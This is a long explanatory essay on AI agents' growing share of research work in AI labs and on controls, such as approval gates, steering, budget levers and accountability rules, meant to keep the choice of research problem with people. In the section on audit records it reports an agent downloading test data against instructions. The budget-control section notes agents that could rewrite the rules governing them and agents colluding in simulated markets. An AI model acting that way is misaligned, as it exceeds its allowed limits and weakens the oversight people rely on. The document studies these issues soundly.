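Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, also gives figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. Monitoring is probably easier because someone has usually decided in advance what counts as a problem.

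Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise. Suppose the success rates for monitoring and for the hardest kind of code stay at 79% and 25%. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are that kind of code, the overall rate is about 36%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise monitoring to two fifths, the overall rate rises to about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. The real mix is more varied, but the same effect can occur with any number of task types.

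For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring success, but it probably removes much open-ended research, where people can argue for months about a result's value. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Correcting a file name and telling the agent to abandon its approach would each count as one intervention, although only the second changes the direction of the research.

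According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. Work that looked finished could also contain mistakes that took a person substantial effort to correct.

### Where the main ideas came from

According to OpenAI's September report, people still decide what matters most in the company's research, which ideas and results deserve more work, and whether a system should be scaled up, paused or released. This description covers three of the four roles in a decision but leaves out proposing the options. A research director who picks one of five projects would fit it even if an agent had proposed all five.

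For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Some worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Others worked on post-training, which adjusts how the model behaves, or on safety monitoring. Infobae gives their answers:

| Researchers | GPT-6 Astra, released in September | GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |
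|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the main ideas came from people | Some ideas came out of conversations with Codex |
| Post-training and safety monitoring | All came from people | All came from people |

One pretraining researcher credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a modification. Most tallies would probably count that as a human idea, but the researcher might have given up on it without the modification.

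Asking people is more informative than counting tokens, because a researcher knows which sentence in a long conversation changed the project. But people may overstate their own part in an idea, and a company that sells Codex has a reason to publicise what Codex contributed. The question also covered only ideas that made it into a finished model, so the answers leave out any ideas that an agent proposed and researchers rejected, as well as subjects that nobody considered. A change in one group between two models is too little evidence of a trend.

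Researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40% of the team. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer assisted by a model from 2024. However, researchers who would replace an engineer with an agent may still want to decide what either of them works on.

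### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three kinds of measurement in September 2026. One of them, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses another scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the lowest level and the top three:

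| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without human involvement |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5.

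"Leads" is a generous word for Claude's role at AL4. A person might write "find out why the model gets worse in long conversations" and leave the rest to Claude, but that person has already chosen the problem. Identifying the problem appears on this scale only at AL5, which also requires Claude to do everything else. If Claude picked its own problem but needed a person's approval before deploying the solution, the work wouldn't qualify for AL5. Claude could therefore take over much of problem selection without changing the index.

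Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records. A decision made in a meeting might appear in those records as a single line, or not at all, while the months of coding that followed would leave thousands of messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work that AI produced.

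### Why a share of tasks isn't a share of decisions

Suppose a team's project consists of 100 tasks. Four of them set its direction: choosing the problem, choosing which explanation to test first, deciding whether to continue after a pilot, and deciding which result to build on. The other 96 are coding, monitoring, analysis and writing. Here are three ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | Tasks that AI leads | Share of tasks | Directional decisions AI makes |
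|---|---|---|---|
| AI does some of the coding and monitoring | 26 | 26% | 0 of 4 |
| AI does nearly everything except the four decisions | 90 | 90% | 0 of 4 |
| AI makes the four decisions and does 22 other tasks | 26 | 26% | 4 of 4 |

The first and third arrangements have the same score, but in the third, AI decides what everybody works on. The second scores far higher, even though people still control the research direction. Counting tasks gives each one equal weight, but the choice of problem determines what most of the other 99 tasks will be.

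Weighting the tasks by hours wouldn't help, because directional decisions often take little time. How researchers divide their own time could be more revealing. Suppose a researcher spends 5 hours of a 50-hour week deciding what to work on and 45 on everything else. If agents make everything else nine times faster, the same work takes 10 hours, and deciding takes up half of that time instead of a tenth. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the researcher could work at most ten times faster, unless agents also took over some of the deciding.

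OpenAI wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers allocate their time, among other measures, because benchmark scores may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. If researchers spent a growing share of their time choosing directions, people would probably still be making those choices. If they spent fewer hours on it while the number of projects grew, agents might be taking over, or people might be choosing less carefully.

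Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, people gave an AI model the failures to fix and let it choose the methods.

That gives the model more freedom than a coding task does. If one of the failures were that a chatbot agrees with whatever the user says, one method might train it on examples of polite disagreement, and another might penalise agreement so heavily that it starts to contradict users who are right. The choice of method affects how the chatbot behaves well beyond the original problem. But a failure that nobody had listed would go unfixed, however good the methods were. People also chose the problem in Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors.

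### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises the main findings. Since October 2025, scores on a set of benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but people still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants. According to Globaia, METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

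The size of the speed-up depends heavily on what people count. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implied each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, if the new code was as good as the old. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed. These figures cover different groups and periods, so they need not match. Still, part of the gap between 12 and 1.9 may exist because faster coding helps less with choosing experiments, waiting for computers and working out what the results mean.

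The benchmark measure can't identify who chose the research direction. Scores would rise if agents carried out excellent projects, whether people or agents had chosen them. Anthropic's internal records may contain evidence that could distinguish these cases, but outside readers can't check much of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

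In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike the company, METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How long people expect to keep the choice

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, described a more cautious plan in which people and machines would work in "tandem" and people would still decide what is worth doing. The Decoder quoted their post in the headline *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

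OpenAI still aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but now plans for it to work under human supervision. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* describes it as a system that would generate research questions and run experiments with less supervision than today's agents. That is compatible with the June post if the system proposes questions and people choose among them, but those people would then depend on the system to propose the right ones.

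OpenAI's researchers generally thought they were still better than agents at choosing promising research directions. Some complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that needed close checking. One pretraining researcher also reported being better than agents at judging ideas, but had no confidence that this would last long.

That is only one person's forecast, though Anthropic's next-step comparison gives it some support. Newer models did better than older ones, but researchers who were already on a good track still usually beat the models. Anthropic doesn't commit to one outcome, and its June report included a scenario in which people keep control of the direction and another in which AI fully takes over improving itself.

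Altman and Pachocki's view and the researcher's doubt could both be right, because the two executives were describing a future they want, while the researcher was predicting who will be better at judging ideas. OpenAI could keep people in charge of its priorities even after agents became the better judges, but this would be harder to justify if a competitor let its agents choose and made faster progress. People could also keep the formal right to choose while approving nearly everything the agents recommended, particularly if they had many proposals to review in little time.

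AI companies are in a good position to test whether people still judge research ideas better than agents do. Before a batch of experiments, researchers and an agent could rank the same 40 ideas without seeing each other's lists. The team would then run the top ten from each list and a few from the bottom, and people who didn't know the rankings would judge the results. Without the low-ranked ideas, the team couldn't find out what both lists had wrongly dismissed. The test would still leave out any idea that wasn't among the 40, so the company would also have to record who wrote those 40.

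## Controls that keep the choice of problem with people

AI companies say that people still set their research priorities. An organisation that wants to keep it that way can make its agents stop until somebody chooses a question, control what they can spend, or adopt rules that hold a person responsible. Any of these controls can be formally in place without changing much. Khuat and colleagues wrote that AutoML should remove the need for people to take part but leave them the option. A manager who has only five minutes and a list of eight titles to choose from can take part formally, but has little chance to judge the choices.

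### What practitioners say they want

In *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021), Wang, Liao and other IBM researchers surveyed people at a large IT company who had worked on machine-learning projects. The researchers divided a project into ten stages and asked how much automation respondents had and wanted at each. Only 75 of the 217 qualified respondents finished the survey, though the results include partial answers.

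Most respondents did the work by hand and wanted more help. On average across the stages, 42% preferred a system that makes suggestions while a person directs it, and 14% wanted full automation. But people in every role wanted the first stage, gathering requirements and formulating the problem, to stay relatively manual. This included domain experts and support staff, who wanted a lot of automation almost everywhere else. They may have valued this decision more than the others or, as Wang and colleagues suggest, found it hard to imagine what automating this stage would look like. A language model can now suggest a prediction target in seconds, so the same people might answer differently today.

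For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 17 analysts and 12 managers about AutoML. Only eight of them were active users. Several worried that untrained colleagues would automate bad decisions, and one wanted to restrict the tools to data scientists. Some also wanted less human involvement. One saw plenty of room for people in the process, but said the manual part was "getting cut out as much as possible". The researchers, who both worked for the visualisation company Tableau, concluded that human involvement is valuable at the right time and in the right way.

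One interviewee described running a default model for each new client, showing them the results, and using their reaction to decide what to build. This is a quick way to find out what clients want, but it also means they see the software's output before they say what they need. A hospital manager who sees an analysis of readmissions may spend the whole meeting discussing readmissions and never mention emergency visits.

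For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), Ai2, a nonprofit institute that builds AI systems for science, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences about more recent tools. Many were happy to hand over data processing, coding and paperwork, which could free time for developing new ideas. Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. That is a sensible precaution, because a scientist who has only ever picked from an agent's list may not learn to notice what is missing from it.

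All three studies recorded what people said they wanted or did, and none observed them making decisions. People who want to choose the question may still accept the top suggestion when tired or rushed. *Atria Dawn* gives some evidence about practice. In the most common arrangement it reports for decisions about methods, AI proposes options and a person selects one, which is close to what the largest share of the IBM team's respondents preferred. It doesn't show how carefully people considered the options.

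### Stopping until somebody chooses

A human gate is a point where an automated process stops until a person chooses or approves. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *HLER*, described a system for research in economics with two gates:

1. Software lists the variables in a dataset and summarises them.
2. A language model uses the summary to propose research questions, and the software screens them for feasibility.
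3. **First gate:** a researcher picks a question or asks for a new batch.
4. Agents run the statistics and write a paper, then revise it in response to an automated reviewer.
5. **Second gate:** the researcher decides whether to finalise the paper.

When the language model saw a summary of the data, 87% of the questions it proposed across 14 runs were feasible with the available data, compared with 41% when it received only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. The difference is a good reason to show the model a summary, but it doesn't measure the effect of the gate, because both figures describe the questions before anyone had chosen among them. Zhu and Wang didn't test a version without the gates.

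The review scores suggest that the first gate has more influence on originality. Between the first and final drafts, the average score for clarity rose from 4.3 to 6.4 out of 10, while novelty rose only from 5.2 to 5.5. Revision seems to have improved the presentation much more than the underlying idea, though the scores may be too generous because the reviewer used the same language model as the writer.

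A researcher at the first gate has a real choice, since each run produced between five and six questions on average, few enough to consider properly. A run costs about a dollar and takes 20 to 25 minutes, so changing direction takes little money or time. The main restriction is the data. If the hospital used the system on Fraser Health's records to ask whether calls work better on the evening of discharge, the question would fail the feasibility check, because the nurses called about 48 hours after discharge. Somebody would have to think of that question without the system's help and run a new trial.

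The second gate is harder to use well. The final paper in Zhu and Wang's case study was 7,282 words long. At 240 words a minute, reading it once takes about half an hour, which is longer than a typical run, and checking the analysis would take even longer.

Cheap runs also make it tempting to try many questions and publish the best result. Suppose a researcher tests eight questions and there is no real effect behind any of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is

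$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The system records the rejected questions, so a reader with access to the record could see how many there were. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem, and that researchers still need to correct for the number of tests and report every question they considered.

### Steering between rounds

A person who chooses only at the start can't respond to what the agent finds. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) describes the harder problem as building systems that scientists can steer when new evidence changes which hypotheses to pursue. *DiscoveryAgent* lets a scientist steer the work between rounds of research. After each round, the agent proposes hypotheses for the next, and the scientist can select, edit or replace them. The agent then works alone until the round ends, so the scientist doesn't have to approve every step.

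The team compared a steered and an unsteered run on a biology task, predicting how small changes to a protein affect what it does. The median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without, and the steered run did better on 134 of 217 datasets. The team says it can't credit the whole advantage to steering, because the systems it compared also differed in their research budgets and how they ran. A simpler coding agent that kept working towards a fixed goal, also without steering, reached 0.530.

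People had also fixed the target and the metric for that task, so the scientist was steering the method. Three case studies come closer to the choice of problem:

- **An astronomer** had to keep restating the goal in the early rounds of a 16-round project. The agent could concentrate on identifying nearby galaxies or on estimating every galaxy's distance, and a model that improved at one didn't always improve at the other.
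- **An economist** started with a broad collection of US survey data and narrowed the project to the cost of home insurance in Florida. The agent kept trying to explain what had caused the changes it found, while the economist wanted to describe them accurately first, and had to correct it between rounds.
- **A computational biologist** compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student. The agent's first hypotheses often needed substantial editing before they asked a meaningful biological question.

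In the biology project, the agent still proposed the hypothesis behind the main finding, that genes that both respond to many others and influence many others are more often linked to autoimmune disease. The biologist had set the broad topic and decided which directions to pursue. Most of the value of such a gate may come from the editing, which would be impossible in a system with only "approve" and "reject" buttons.

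### What a person can find out in an hour

A scientist who doesn't know what went wrong in the last round can't choose the next one well. To test how much people can find out, the *DiscoveryAgent* team inserted errors into a paper about one of the agent's projects and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had an audit agent that could search the project's full record and answer questions about it.

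| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Each group had only four people, so the exact figures are uncertain, and the team testing the audit agent also chose the errors. But the average of 0.25 in the first column is a warning for anyone who relies on a gate. It means that the four reviewers without the audit agent found one inserted error between them, so three found none. A hospital manager would probably have less than an hour for the review and wouldn't read the code.

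A good record also lets people return to an earlier point in a project. In the protein project, an audit found that the unsteered agent had downloaded test data despite instructions not to. The team restored the project to the end of round five and continued with stricter controls. A scientist who had chosen a poor hypothesis could do the same without losing the earlier work.

The audit agent mainly checks whether the evidence supports a claim. It could confirm that a model's readmission figures match the hospital's records without checking whether the hospital should predict emergency visits instead.

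### How often people overrule the first suggestion

A gate has no effect if people always accept the first suggestion, so it matters how often they overrule the suggestions. Zhu and Wang don't report this rate. The scientists who used *DiscoveryAgent* describe frequent corrections, but the results don't include a count. Most of Kuaishou's rejected ideas failed for practical reasons, so its rejection rate is a poor measure of how often people disagreed with the agents' priorities.

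In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, the researcher who picked ideas by hand from the agent's pool disagreed with about two thirds of the agent's choices. One researcher's choices can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that a person who looks through the whole pool will often disagree with the agent's ranking.

People may disagree less when the software shows them a short ranked list. In the one selection that Zhu and Wang describe in detail, the researcher took the top-ranked of eight questions: whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women in China. As the paper describes it, the main analysis estimated how people's occupations were related to their own education, not the difference between men and women. The question had passed the feasibility screen and the human gate, and the paper went through three rounds of automated revision.

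A low rate of overruling is hard to interpret, because the first suggestion may be the best one. A research group could test this by showing the same eight questions to many researchers in different orders. If the researchers tend to choose the same question wherever it appears, they are probably judging the questions, but if they usually choose whichever comes first, they are following the list. The group should also ask some of them to write their own question before seeing any suggestions, because reordering the list can't reveal what it left out.

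### Controlling the budget

Gates become impractical when thousands of agents need approval at once. *A Society of Researchers* proposes that agents compete for computing time, much as scientists compete for grants, while one person governs the budget. The paper calls this person the mayor and describes four levers. The hospital examples here are invented:

| Lever | What the mayor controls | At the hospital |
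|---|---|---|
| Calls | The brief, budget and time limit for proposals | "Help patients in their first week at home", $20,000, three months |
| Invitations | Which groups of agents can apply | Groups that study home visits as well as telephone calls |
| Review | How AI judges assess the proposals | A judge that scores the likely benefit to patients |
| Pool | The total computing budget | $100,000 for the year |

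Each lead agent decides whether to apply for a project, rather than being assigned one by the mayor. An agent that declines must write an argument against doing the work. This could be valuable to the mayor, who would otherwise hear only from agents applying for the money. Three AI judges then separately score each proposal on its method, value for money and boldness.

In the paper's test, Research City, the mayor asked for better ways to carry out the first stage of training language models. The agents read the literature and settled on building a large model from a smaller trained one. The mayor based each later call on the agents' papers. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other groups that tested the claim disagreed, and nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers.

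The mayor wrote every call, but the agents supplied most of the details. A short brief can still have a large effect. In Fujimura's experiments, a single sentence naming the area seems to have changed nearly all the candidate questions. The mayor could later have refused to fund more work on growing models and asked for something else, but to do so with confidence, the mayor would have needed to know which alternatives the agents had passed over.

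One small call attracted nearly 100 proposals, and at ten minutes each the mayor would need more than 16 hours to read them all. The researchers suggest limiting the number of proposals from each group or charging for applications. If the mayor reads only the winners, the judges' habits determine which questions a person considers. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two judges did. The researchers don't yet know whether the proposals were timid or the judge was harsh.

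The budget is the most secure control, but also the least precise. Calls, invitations and review instructions are all text, and the paper points out that agents asked to improve their own institutions could rewrite text. Agents can't enlarge the funding pool, but if the hospital halved it to $50,000, it might just get half as many studies of text messages. To move the research to home visits, the hospital would have to rely on the controls that agents might be able to change.

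Enforced limits seem to work better than instructions. The paper cites an experiment with simulated markets in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between AI agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. But limits cover only what their designers thought of. In Research City, one agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another group's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results.

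The researchers haven't compared this arrangement with a central planner or with agents working independently on the same budget, so there is no evidence yet that it produces better questions.

### Rules that make a person responsible

Journals, patent offices, funders and regulators already have rules that reserve certain decisions for people, but most of these rules don't cover the choice of problem.

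The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has held since 2023 that chatbots can't be authors, because they can't take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. A human author must help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept accountability for it. The author must also contribute substantially either to the study's conception or design, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data. A doctor who analysed the data could therefore be an author even if the study's question came entirely from an agent.

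American patent law sets a different test, which is whether a person conceived the invention. Conceiving it means having a specific and settled idea of the solution, so a general goal or a research plan isn't enough. The US Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance on inventions made with AI treats AI as a tool and allows only people to be inventors. A chemist who asks an agent for a drug that lowers creatinine has chosen the problem, but may not qualify as the inventor of the molecule it returns. The chemist could qualify by working out the solution to a problem that an agent identified.

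The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) comes closer to protecting the choice of question. In July 2025 it announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. It also limited each principal investigator to six applications a year, which resembles the cap proposed for Research City. But the origin of an idea is hard to check. If an agent suggests a question in conversation and the scientist writes every word of the application, software that detects AI-generated text will not detect the agent's contribution.

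The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems according to their intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider, usually the developer, specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could describe a system's purpose as "helping hospitals decide which discharged patients to call" without mentioning whether it predicts readmissions or emergency visits. For high-risk systems, the provider must also document what the system is designed to optimise. That would record the choice of target, though the Act doesn't require that a person came up with it. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

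None of these rules requires the responsible person to have had enough time or seen any alternatives. A scientist who approved an agent's question in ten seconds can still sign the paper. Having to answer for the result may make people more careful, but a signature alone can't show that they were.

The EU Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can disregard or override its output. If the hospital's system were high-risk, a nurse could call a patient who wasn't on the list. Doing so every day wouldn't change what the model predicts, because the override applies to individual results and the target was set before she saw the first list.
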